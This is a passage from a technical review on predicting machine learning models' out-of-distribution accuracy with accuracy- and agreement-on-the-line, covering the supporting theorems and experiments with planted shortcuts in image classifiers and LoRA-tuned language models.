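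Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the runs differ. They started the final layer, or *head*, from different random weights, shuffled the training data differently, or gave each run its own random 10% of the data. In one set of experiments they trained only a new head on CLIP, and in another they fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

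Only random heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the agreement points still formed a straight line, but it was too close to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement, so it underestimated the loss of accuracy. The ALine-D errors below are percentages of the true score, so an error of 10% on a score of 50 is 5 points.

| What differed between runs | CLIP, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
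|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

This nearly reverses the CIFAR-100 result, where different training data made runs disagree the most. Saxena and colleagues suggest that light fine-tuning changes which sources of randomness matter, and that these sources may affect agreement on OOD data differently from agreement on ID data. All three methods worked when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from scratch for up to 200 passes, and when GPT-2 generated its answers instead of marking a span of the text. The rule about random heads is therefore specific to a certain kind of fine-tuning, and a developer with a different set-up would have to test it again.

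The CLIP result also qualifies the claim that only neural networks show the effect. A new final layer on frozen features is a linear classifier, and linear classifiers on raw pixels had not shown matching lines. The features apparently matter more than the type of classifier.

The most useful result for work across model sizes comes from Saxena and colleagues, who fine-tuned 11 language models, from OPT-125M to three models with 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested them on passages from other sources. Despite differences in size and pretraining data, the models lay on one accuracy line, and the agreement line closely matched it. ALine-D's error was between 1.6% and 6.3% on the four shifted sets. One line therefore covered a 56-fold range of sizes, but the researchers did not back-test it by leaving out the largest models and forecasting them from the rest.

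That line depended on fine-tuning. When checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo, another 7-billion-parameter language model, were tested zero-shot, accuracy and agreement each followed a line only weakly.

### Adapting the models to restore the line

On some shifts where the line fails, *test-time adaptation* can restore it by adjusting a trained network to unlabelled OOD inputs as it processes them. One method, TENT, changes the settings of the network's normalisation layers to make its answers more confident. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied seven such methods to more than 30 architectures in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*.

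On Camelyon17, TENT raised *R*² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. With the best adaptation method, the error of the ALine estimates fell from about 13 percentage points to 1.4 on Camelyon17, and from 10.8 to 2.3 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. Adaptation can bring models closer to a line without closing the accuracy gap. On ImageNet pictures with one kind of noise, accuracy after adaptation was still about 40 percentage points below ID accuracy, even though the models lay close to a line.

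The benefit depended on which part of the network the method changed. A method that adjusted only the final classifier left the *R*² for agreement at 0.46 on the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. On the camera-trap photographs, adaptation made little difference to the estimates. The estimates also apply only to the adapted network, so they don't help a developer who plans to deploy the original one. There is no obvious reason for adaptation to remove a shortcut, since making a network more confident in its current answers could just as easily reinforce the shortcut.

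### How a shared shortcut misleads the method

ALine can correct for errors that models share on ID data, because those errors raise ID agreement too. But a shortcut's answer is usually right on ID data, so the shared errors it causes are absent there.

If two classifiers each give the shortcut's wrong answer on 80% of cases in a conflict set, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.8 · 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are right on 0.2 · 0.2 = 4%. When there are only two possible answers, two wrong classifiers must give the same one, so these classifiers agree on 68% of cases although each is right on only 20%. Two classifiers that were each right on 80% of cases, again with independent errors, would also agree on 68%. Kirsch and Gal use the same calculation in an example where estimating accuracy from agreement gives 68%, but the true accuracy is 38%.

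Across a family of models, the same arithmetic can reverse the direction of a forecast. Suppose that the shortcut is always right on ID data and always wrong on the conflict set, and that a small, a medium and a large classifier follow it in 80%, 90% and 95% of cases. Those are also their ID accuracies, and their conflict-set accuracies are 20%, 10% and 5%. Two classifiers that follow the shortcut at rates *r* and *r′*, independently of each other, agree on a share

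*r* · *r′* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *r′*)

of cases. This is the same in both settings, because only the correct labels have changed and the classifiers' answers do not depend on them. Every pair thus lies exactly on the diagonal, so the agreement line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an *R*² of 1. ALine would estimate conflict-set accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%. The true accuracy line is perfectly straight as well, but its slope is −1.

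More possible answers help only if the errors are scattered across them. With ten answers, two classifiers that are each right on 20% of cases and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong answers would agree on about 11% of cases. If all their errors went to the shortcut's answer, they would still agree on 68%.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 ResNets on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and identified the main patterns in each network's last internal layer, which they called its features. Pairs of networks that shared many features tended to make the same mistakes. More networks learned a feature when it appeared in more images. Many runs are therefore likely to learn a shortcut that is present in most of the training data, and if they also fail on the same conflict cases,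 their agreement will be higher than 68%.

They also found that the gap between agreement and accuracy varies with the kind of image, even without a shift between training and test data. When they sorted CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were and trained separate networks on each fifth, agreement exceeded accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Researchers have directly measured a very similar problem, overestimated OOD accuracy, in experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts.

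### What a straight agreement line can and cannot detect

Baek and colleagues recommend checking whether the agreement points form a line before trusting an estimate. The check needs no OOD labels and catches some important failures. On Camelyon17, agreement was as scattered as accuracy, so a developer would have known not to rely on the line. If that scatter comes from networks depending on staining colour to different degrees, the check can detect a shortcut that some models use much more than others, but not one that they all use, or one whose use varies consistently with their ID accuracy, as in the example above.

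ALine-D's accuracy estimates can be badly wrong even when agreement has a fairly high *R*². Saxena and colleagues set aside shifts where agreement had an *R*² of 0.95 or less. One of these, CIFAR-100 with a glass-like blur, had an *R*² of 0.93, and ALine-D's error was 66% of the true accuracy. Among the shifts they kept, errors still reached 18%.

Even a perfectly straight agreement line may have the wrong slope or intercept. CIFAR-10.2 is a mild case, and the fine-tuned models that differed only in data order are a more serious one. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) proved in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* that, for a simple kind of two-layer network, the lines for error and disagreement can have the same slope but different intercepts. In their experiments with such networks, disagreement followed a line on Camelyon17 while error showed no clear trend, contrary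 to the pattern Baek and colleagues had found. They attribute this to a change in how labels relate to images, which affects a model's error but not its answers, and so not its disagreement with other models.

Some labels are therefore hard to avoid, though a few may be enough. If ALine's estimate of 95% were correct, the large classifier in the invented family above should get about 19 of 20 labelled conflict cases right. At its true accuracy of 5%, it would get about one right. When nobody suspects the shortcut, the labelled cases would have to come from a random sample of OOD data, which would need to be much larger if conflict cases are rare.

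## Mathematical results on when the line holds

The surveys found that models fall close to a line on some shifts and scatter on others, but did not establish why. Several theorems give conditions under which the line holds or fails, for models simple enough to analyse exactly.

### A line between two Gaussian classes

Miller and colleagues proved that a line must appear in a setting with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a mean μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on each number, and inputs of class −1 scatter in the same way around −μ. The shift changes the mean and the noise to

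μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the distance between the classes and γ rescales the noise. Δ is a vector of length 1 in a uniformly random direction, and β sets how far the mean moves along it.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. Let *w* be the list of weights, rescaled to length 1, which changes none of the answers. The line then follows in four steps:

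1. The classifier is right when the total *w·x*, multiplied by the correct label, is positive. On ID data this product has a normal distribution with mean *w·μ* and standard deviation σ.
2. ID accuracy is therefore Φ(*w·μ*/σ), which is *w·μ*/σ in probit units.
3. After the shift, the mean is α(*w·μ*) + β(*w·Δ*) and the standard deviation is γσ. Dividing one by the other gives

   Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (*w·Δ*)

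4. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The product *w·Δ* is typically about 1/√*d*, so the last term nearly vanishes and leaves a line with slope α/γ.

More exactly, with probability at least 1 − *p*, the distance from the line in probit units is at most

(β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/*p*) / *d*)

Miller and colleagues simulated this with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, which gives a slope of 0.7. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 in probit units, so the line predicts 0.90 on OOD data, or about 81.5% accuracy. Their other settings were β = 0.5, σ ≈ 0.032 and *d* = 100,000. With these, the bound on deviation from the line is 0.14 with 95% probability, so the OOD accuracy should be between about 78% and 85%. Making the bound hold for 1,000 classifiers at once raises it only to 0.23. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests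 followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof does not cover them.

The theorem explains why the survey lines are straight better than it explains where they lie. The line it predicts always passes through 50% on both axes, whereas most of the fitted lines had intercepts well below zero. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that their model cannot predict which real shifts will produce a line.

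### A shift aimed at what the model learned

The proof assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier's weights. If Δ is random, any classifier trained only on ID data meets this condition, because that data contains no information about Δ. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates the condition, because the training data determines which cue works as a shortcut and also pushes the classifier's weights towards that cue. The product *w·Δ* can then be large and need not shrink as *d* grows.

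Miller and colleagues simulated such a case by choosing one trained classifier and setting Δ to −0.03 times the direction of its weights. With the settings above, the last term becomes −0.47, so if that classifier had 90% ID accuracy, its OOD accuracy would be about 66% instead of 81.5%. Other classifiers lose accuracy to the extent that their weights point the same way. If Δ had length 1 instead of 0.03, the targeted classifier would get almost every answer wrong.

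A two-feature example shows how this affects a plot of many models. Suppose an intended feature and a shortcut are equally informative in training, each with a class mean of 1 and noise of 1, and the shift reverses the shortcut's relationship to the class.

| Weight on intended feature | Weight on shortcut | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.94 | 0.34 | 90.0% | 72.5% |
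| 0.71 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 90.0% | 27.5% |

Two of these classifiers have 90% ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracies differ by 45 points. If the models in a family matched the first three rows in order of increasing size, ID accuracy would rise with size and OOD accuracy would fall.

Pretraining can break the independence in a helpful way, because broad data may contain information about Δ. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution resembling the shifted one. The extra examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each amount, the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line, although the theorem does not guarantee these lines.

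The noise variances must also stay in the same proportion to one another. Miller and colleagues simulated inputs with 500 coordinates, of which 490 had a noise variance of 1/2 and ten had a variance of 1/200. The shift added 1/8 to every variance. A classifier that uses only the noisy coordinates and has 90% ID accuracy would fall to about 87%, but one that reaches 90% using only the quiet coordinates would fall to about 60%. The quiet coordinates behave much like a shortcut because they have unusually little noise in training and are much less reliable after the shift. Classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on the sum of their squared weights did better on the shifted data.

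### Models that get the same cases right

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derived an approximate line without assuming Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They assume instead that a more accurate model gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one does. In symbols, for any two models,

P(weaker model right and stronger model wrong) ≤ ζ

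where P is the probability on ID data and ζ is small. They checked this on 66 ImageNet models. The probability was below 9% for every pair, and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

This is not sufficient on its own. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. Suppose also that the shift quadruples the share of examples that the middle model gets right and the weakest gets wrong, and removes those that only the strongest gets right. The accuracies could then become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

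Mania and Sra therefore also limit the size of the shift. For any three models, they consider each pattern of right and wrong answers, such as "only the strongest is right", leaving out the two patterns where all three are right or all are wrong. If a pattern has probability P on ID data and Q on OOD data, they require

(1 − δ₁)P − ν₁ ≤ Q ≤ (1 + δ₂)P + ν₂

When ζ is zero, there is a line, in raw accuracies, from which no model is further than

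(25/64) · (highest minus lowest ID accuracy) · (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 · max(ν₁, ν₂)

For ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, Mania and Sra measured δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. Accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so the formula allows a distance of about 11 points, but the largest distance from the actual fitted line was 4.4 points. The guarantee is therefore quite loose. It also does not strictly apply to these models, because their ζ is above zero.

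The conditions help explain how a shortcut can make a forecast fail even though it looked reliable on ID data. The invented small and medium models above follow the shortcut in 50% and 80% of cases. If they err independently, the small model is right and the medium one wrong in only 4.7% of ID cases, which would look normal among the ImageNet models. On the conflict set this happens in 29.4% of cases, more than six times as often, whereas the ImageNet values would allow a rise to only about 8%. Measuring ζ on ID data cannot reveal this increase because conflict cases are too rare there.

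A larger model can also violate conditions that every smaller model satisfied. Mania and Sra suggest this may be why CLIP lies above the line, since its training data could make it right on different cases from earlier models. They also do not know why models are so similar, so their result gives no reason to expect the similarity to continue at larger sizes.

Their analysis also raises doubt about the shape of the trend. On the ImageNet models, a line fitted to probit-transformed accuracies had an *R*² of 0.998, and two joined line segments fitted to the raw accuracies had an *R*² of 0.997. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but they could diverge beyond the most accurate model in the fit.

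### A lower bound on OOD error

A line with a negative slope would mislead a developer more than scatter would. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier that uses features it does not need. They divide the inputs into *signal features*, which are enough to classify every case correctly, and *nuisance features*, which are not needed. The shift leaves the signal features unchanged and adds independent random amounts to the nuisance features. Nuisance features may still predict the label in training, so a shortcut can be one of them.

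Let *n* be the number of nuisance features to which the trained classifier gives a non-zero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Bounded sensitivity.** Each of those *n* weights has a size between τ and *M*, with τ above zero.
- **Negative alignment.** On average, the shift pushes the classifier's total downwards. If νᵢ is the average change in feature *i*, then −Σ*w*ᵢνᵢ / Σ|*w*ᵢ| is at least some positive number *g*.
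- **Small margin.** Before the shift, no positive total is larger than τ*gn*.

Let *C* be the largest positive total before the shift, and let *s* measure the spread of the random changes. For any input that the classifier had labelled positive, the probability that the shift turns the total negative or zero is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = *n*(τ*g* − *C*/*n*)² / (2*s*²*M*²)

The average push is at least τ*gn*, so it grows at least in proportion to *n*. The random part of the change grows only as √*n*, because independent changes partly cancel. With many nuisance features, the push therefore almost always overturns the answer. If τ = 0.1, *M* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *C* = 1, the probability that the answer is overturned is at least 27% when *n* is 40, 86% when it is 100 and 99% when it is 200.

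Sanyal and colleagues relax the margin condition so that only a share of the inputs must have small totals, and the bound on OOD error scales with that share. The alignment condition matters more for forecasting because it depends on both the classifier and the shift. Miller and colleagues' proof assumes the opposite, that the shift is independent of the classifier, which makes the shift's push on the classifier negligible.

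The theorem takes the classifier's nuisance weights as given. Sanyal and colleagues attribute them to wrong labels in the training data. The signal features cannot account for a wrong label, so a classifier that fits every training label must use nuisance features to memorise the wrong ones. They proved a version of this for the smallest set of weights that fits all the labels. A larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them, and in their experiments training on one could raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy.

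### Why training can favour the shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training itself. The inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the intended feature is their combination. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of training cases. The remaining numbers are random.

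The model is a two-layer network with *p* neurons. Both layers train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a new batch of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, then with high probability the trained network is correct on at least a fraction 1 − *d*^(−*C*) of cases where the shortcut works and at most a fraction *d*^(−*C*) of cases where it fails, for some constant *C*. Shortcut reliance therefore approaches 100% as *d* grows, even with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

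Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut.
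3. For the rest of training, the shortcut suppresses the XOR weights. The training loss gives little weight to cases that the network already gets right by a wide margin, and the shortcut has made nearly all cases like that. The conflicting cases still have large errors, but they are too rare to change the outcome.

If λ stays fixed as *d* grows, the conflicting cases eventually affect what the network learns. The shortcut weights stop growing once the typical margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 when 10% of training cases conflict and 4.6 when 1% do. In simulations with a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. The network eventually became accurate on both kinds of cases.

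LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out when XOR overtakes the shortcut in an idealised single neuron. Writing *m* for log((1 − λ)/λ) and *w*₀ for the starting XOR weight, the time is

log(√*m* / *w*₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)*m*)

With *w*₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes after about 13 units of training time when λ is 10%, 59 when it is 1% and 404 when it is 0.1%. These exact times are not a reliable guide to a full network, and in a simulation with ten neurons and a λ of 10%, XOR stayed suppressed. The delay still matters for forecasting because if every small model stopped training before the crossing, all of them would show near-total reliance on the shortcut, and a model trained for longer might not.

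A shortcut can also keep its influence after training has converged. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The network learns features of large clusters faster. After training, if the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight on a cluster's feature has magnitude π/(*v* + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, the weight is 0.64 for a cluster with 90% of the data and 0.17 for one with 10%. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance matters much less when examples within a cluster are nearly identical.

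### Where model size enters

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the clearest theorem about size. It studies a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained and the first keeps its random starting weights. The network predicts a number, and its performance is measured by squared error instead of accuracy. As the network's width varies, OOD error is an exact linear function of ID error, provided that the network has more neurons than training examples and training has no penalty on large weights. With a penalty the relationship is approximate, and with fewer neurons than examples it clearly fails. A family that includes networks with fewer neurons than examples and networks with more could therefore deviate from the line.

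In this setting, OOD error never rises as the network widens beyond the threshold, as long as the shift preserves the overall scale of the inputs. But the shift changes only how the inputs vary together, not the rule that connects inputs to labels. That rule also has no preferred direction on average, so no cue corresponds to a shortcut that is irrelevant to the answer.

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of network to study disagreement between two networks. Whether disagreement follows a line depends on the networks' width relative to the amount of data, and on whether the two networks share their training data, their random first layer or neither. A penalty on large weights again makes the relationship approximate. A straight agreement line among wide networks therefore does not guarantee one among narrow networks.

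| Result | What varies | Is model size a variable? |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Classifier weights and input dimension | No |
| Mania and Sra | Which cases each model gets right | No |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Network width relative to data | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Network width relative to data, and what two networks share | Yes |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Number and size of nuisance weights | No, although dataset size affects them |
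| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Input dimension, training time and share of conflicting cases | Only as a permitted range of widths |
| Lim and colleagues | Cluster shares and variances | No, width is infinite where it enters |

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers widths from somewhat above log⁵ *d* to a power of *d*, and within that range, widening the network does not stop it from relying on the shortcut. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, repeated passes through the same data or several competing shortcuts. None of these theorems describes how shortcut reliance changes with model size, which a developer would need to know to extrapolate it.

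## Experiments with a planted shortcut

The theorems cover only very simple models, and in the surveys, researchers could only guess which shortcuts their classifiers had learned. In a planted-shortcut experiment, researchers choose a cue, such as the background of a photograph, and set how often it matches the correct label in the training data. They then train many models and test them on data where the cue is less reliable or misleading. Because they control the cue, they can strengthen it while holding other things fixed and see how the trend across models changes.

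### A curve where the surveys found a line

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 image classifiers on each of six datasets, with one classifier for every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Three of the datasets had a planted shortcut. In one, the task was to tell cats from dogs, and 88% of the training cats were indoors and 88% of the training dogs were outdoors. In the other three datasets, one kind of picture was rare, such as cartoons among photographs, but the kind of picture was unrelated to the label.

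Each dataset has a majority group and a minority group. The ID test set mixes them as in training, and the OOD test set has equal numbers of each. With a 90:10 split in training,

ID accuracy = 0.9 · majority accuracy + 0.1 · minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 · majority accuracy + 0.5 · minority accuracy

When the researchers plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models fell close to a single curve, which bent much more on datasets with a shortcut. On the probit scale, the plots were straight lines for datasets without a shortcut, as in the survey by Miller and colleagues, but were still curved for datasets with one. The bend also appeared among networks trained from scratch, networks trained for equally long, and networks trained with three methods designed to cope with distribution shift.

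To test whether the shortcut caused the bend, Liang and colleagues built four versions of one training set. The task was to tell things that move by air (planes and birds) from things that move on land (cars and horses), and the cue was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every version had 10,000 pictures, with 5,000 for each label, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, so these totals cannot explain why the curves differed. The versions differed only in how strongly the label was paired with the cue, and the curve bent more when the pairing was stronger.

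With a shortcut, models with higher majority accuracy have lower minority accuracy along part of the curve. Past a turning point, the two rise together. With the 90:10 split, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls if the minority loses between one and nine points for each point gained on the majority. Suppose a larger model improves from 90% to 96% on the majority and drops from 60% to 40% on the minority. Its ID accuracy rises from 87% to 90.4%, and its OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 68%. If the small models in a family are on one side of the turning point and the large model is on the other, a trend fitted to the small ones will slope in the wrong direction for the large one.

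The researchers also tried the agreement method. On the datasets without a shortcut, agreement between pairs of models followed almost the same curve as accuracy. On the datasets with a shortcut, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so the method would have overestimated OOD accuracy, as expected when models share the errors that a shortcut causes.

Minority accuracy in this study differs slightly from accuracy on a conflict set because the minority group for cats and dogs is the outdoor pictures, which include dogs in their usual setting. The paper also proves a formula for the accuracy gap between the groups, but it assumes that the picture contains no further information about its group once the label is fixed, which rules out a shortcut. A gap can still arise under this assumption if one group has more cats and the classifier is better at cats. If 88% of cats and 12% of dogs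 are indoors, and a classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, its accuracy is 7.6 points higher indoors. Some of the bend may therefore come from classifiers that favour one label, and it is impossible to distinguish this from reliance on the background using the two group accuracies alone.

### When ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions

Sanyal and colleagues, whose theorem gives a lower bound on OOD error, also ran experiments to find out when models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. In one, they trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour matched the label in 35% of one set of training pictures and 70% of another, but in 10% of the test pictures. They varied the width of the networks from 16 to 2,048 neurons and trained each until it fitted every training label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher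 OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were wrong.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images of five kinds of site. They paired each kind with a region of the world in 90% of the training images and corrupted each label with probability 0.5. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images came from later years.

| Regional shortcut | Wrong labels | Network fits every training label | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
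|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | No | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

Removing the regional shortcut but keeping the wrong labels left ID and OOD accuracy almost uncorrelated. The correlation became negative only when the training set contained both the shortcut and the wrong labels, and the models memorised all of it.

Memorisation matters for forecasting because it depends on size. The networks that did not fit every label included narrower ones and ones trained with early stopping or stronger regularisation. Small models in a family could therefore show a positive trend because they cannot memorise the wrong labels, while larger ones show a negative trend. Sanyal and colleagues did not separate these effects, and few developers would knowingly train on labels this noisy.

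They also simulated linear classifiers with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones. With correct labels, more training data raised both ID and OOD accuracy. When 20% of the labels were wrong, more data still raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The classifiers used more of the irrelevant features as the number of wrong labels grew.

This simulation is close to a worst case. The researchers built a separate shift for each trained classifier, pushing the irrelevant features in the direction that would harm that classifier most, whereas a real shift is the same for every model. When they turned the shift away from the most harmful direction, the negative relationship weakened, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees.

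### Larger networks and the worst-off group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size directly in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In one task, models classified people in celebrity portraits as blond or not, with gender as the shortcut. In the other, models distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. The researchers divided the test photographts for each task into four groups by label and cue, and recorded the error in the worst group. The largest models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, which are both conflict cases.

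During training, they weighted the groups so that each counted equally. Without this weighting, worst-group error was high at every size. The narrowest portrait network trained with it had a worst-group error of 25.6%, but the error exceeded 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training photograph. For the birds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of image features. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough to fit every training photograph. Average error fell with size on both tasks, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the rise in worst-group error.

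Their explanation is that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest training cases. In a simulation with 3,000 training cases, the cue matched the label in 2,700 and was easy to read, while the intended feature was noisy. A classifier that used only the cue would have to memorise the 300 conflict cases. One that used only the intended feature could get about 84% of cases right and would have to memorise the other 480 or so. A model large enough to memorise these exceptions therefore has fewer to memorise if it relies on the cue. A small model cannot memorise the conflict cases, and errors on them are weighted heavily, so it does better with the intended feature. The lowest worst-group error in the simulation was 28.5%, in a small model, while the large models levelled off at around 55%.

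Sagawa and colleagues found that growth raised worst-group error only under two conditions:

- **Conflict cases are rare in training.** If the cue matched the label in only half of the 3,000 cases, a model that used it would have to memorise 1,500. In the simulation, larger models then had lower worst-group error.
- **The cue is informative enough compared with the intended feature.** If the cue were just as noisy, a classifier using only the cue would have to memorise about 680 cases, which is more than the 480 for the intended feature.

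They also replaced the cue with uninformative noise, and the lowest worst-group error then came from a large model. This is good evidence that the cue caused the damage.

The researchers reversed the effect of network size in the photograph experiments too. Instead of weighting the groups, they discarded photographs at random until all four groups were the same size, keeping only 3.4% of them. Worst-group error then fell as networks grew. A large network reached 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights, and their average errors were almost the same.

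Weighting photographs and discarding them both balance the groups, but they affect large models differently. For linear classifiers that can fit every training case, weights do not change the solution that training eventually approaches. Discarding photographs does change it, because a model that uses the intended feature then has fewer cases to memorise. A family trained with weights would therefore give the opposite forecast to one trained on the balanced subset for the same task.

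### Planted words in fine-tuned language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The adapter's *rank* limits how many independent directions its changes to the model can take, and developers can vary it separately from model size. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted words such as dates in the training texts of one class and varied both rank and model size.

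Researchers trained a classifier on film reviews in which only those of one class contained a date. When they added a single date to each of the 25,000 test reviews, the classifier assigned 98.7% of them to that class. Half of the test reviews belonged to the other class, so the classifier's shortcut reliance was at least 97%.

To compare model sizes, they instead measured the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on test texts with the planted words minus accuracy on the same texts without them. The gaps below, in percentage points, are for film reviews. In training, half of the reviews in one class had planted words amounting to 10% of their length.

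| Model | Parameters | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.02 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At rank 1, the gap shrinks steadily with size. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model nevertheless had a gap of 12.26 points, where the trend might suggest less than one. Mistral belongs to another family and trained for a different number of steps, so this comparison is not a proper back-test. Family clearly matters, since the gaps of the two 3-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of six at rank 1. Within the OpenELM family, whether the gap grows or shrinks with size depends on rank. On a set of common-sense questions,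 it fell from 9.99 points in the small model to 4.60 in the large one at rank 1, but rose from 9.57 to 9.96 at rank 16.

The measure can also understate how much accurate models rely on the shortcut. As in training, only half of the test reviews in one class contained the planted words, which always indicated the right answer. With two equally weighted classes, the gap is a quarter of the accuracy gained on the reviews with the words. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's gap of 0.95 points corresponds to a gain of 3.8 points on those reviews. If it already classified about 96% of them correctly without the words, following the words every time could not have added more, so its small gap is consistent with complete reliance as well as slight reliance. Mistral's gap corresponds to a gain of 49 points, so it classified at most 51% of those reviews correctly without the words.

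In experiments by Mateos Salles and colleagues, neither larger models nor longer training reliably removed the effect, but longer training reduced it considerably. In the smallest model at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 5.27 after 30,000. The researchers nevertheless conclude that larger models and longer training do not help.

### Adapter rank and the training objective

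For film reviews, a higher rank narrowed the gap when planted words made up 10% of a marked review, but in the smallest model it widened the gap when each marked review had only one planted word. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) explains this by arguing that a planted word shifts the model's internal representation in roughly one direction, so even a rank-1 adapter can use it, whereas a review's meaning takes several directions to capture. On this account, when planting is light, the shortcut alone makes the training error small, so a higher rank mainly strengthens the shortcut. When planting is heavy, the shortcut leaves more of the error in place, and the extra rank goes towards capturing meaning.

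That explanation is incomplete, because half of the reviews in one class had planted words in both experiments, so the shortcut left the same share of reviews unmarked. The pattern also has exceptions. In Arctic-embed-l with one planted word per review, raising the rank from 1 to 64 widened the gap from 0.67 to 3.00 points when the words were country names, but narrowed it from 4.21 to 3.62 when they were dates. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also reports opposite effects across ranks from 4 to 512, with higher ranks more resistant to untargeted bad data but more vulnerable to planted triggers.

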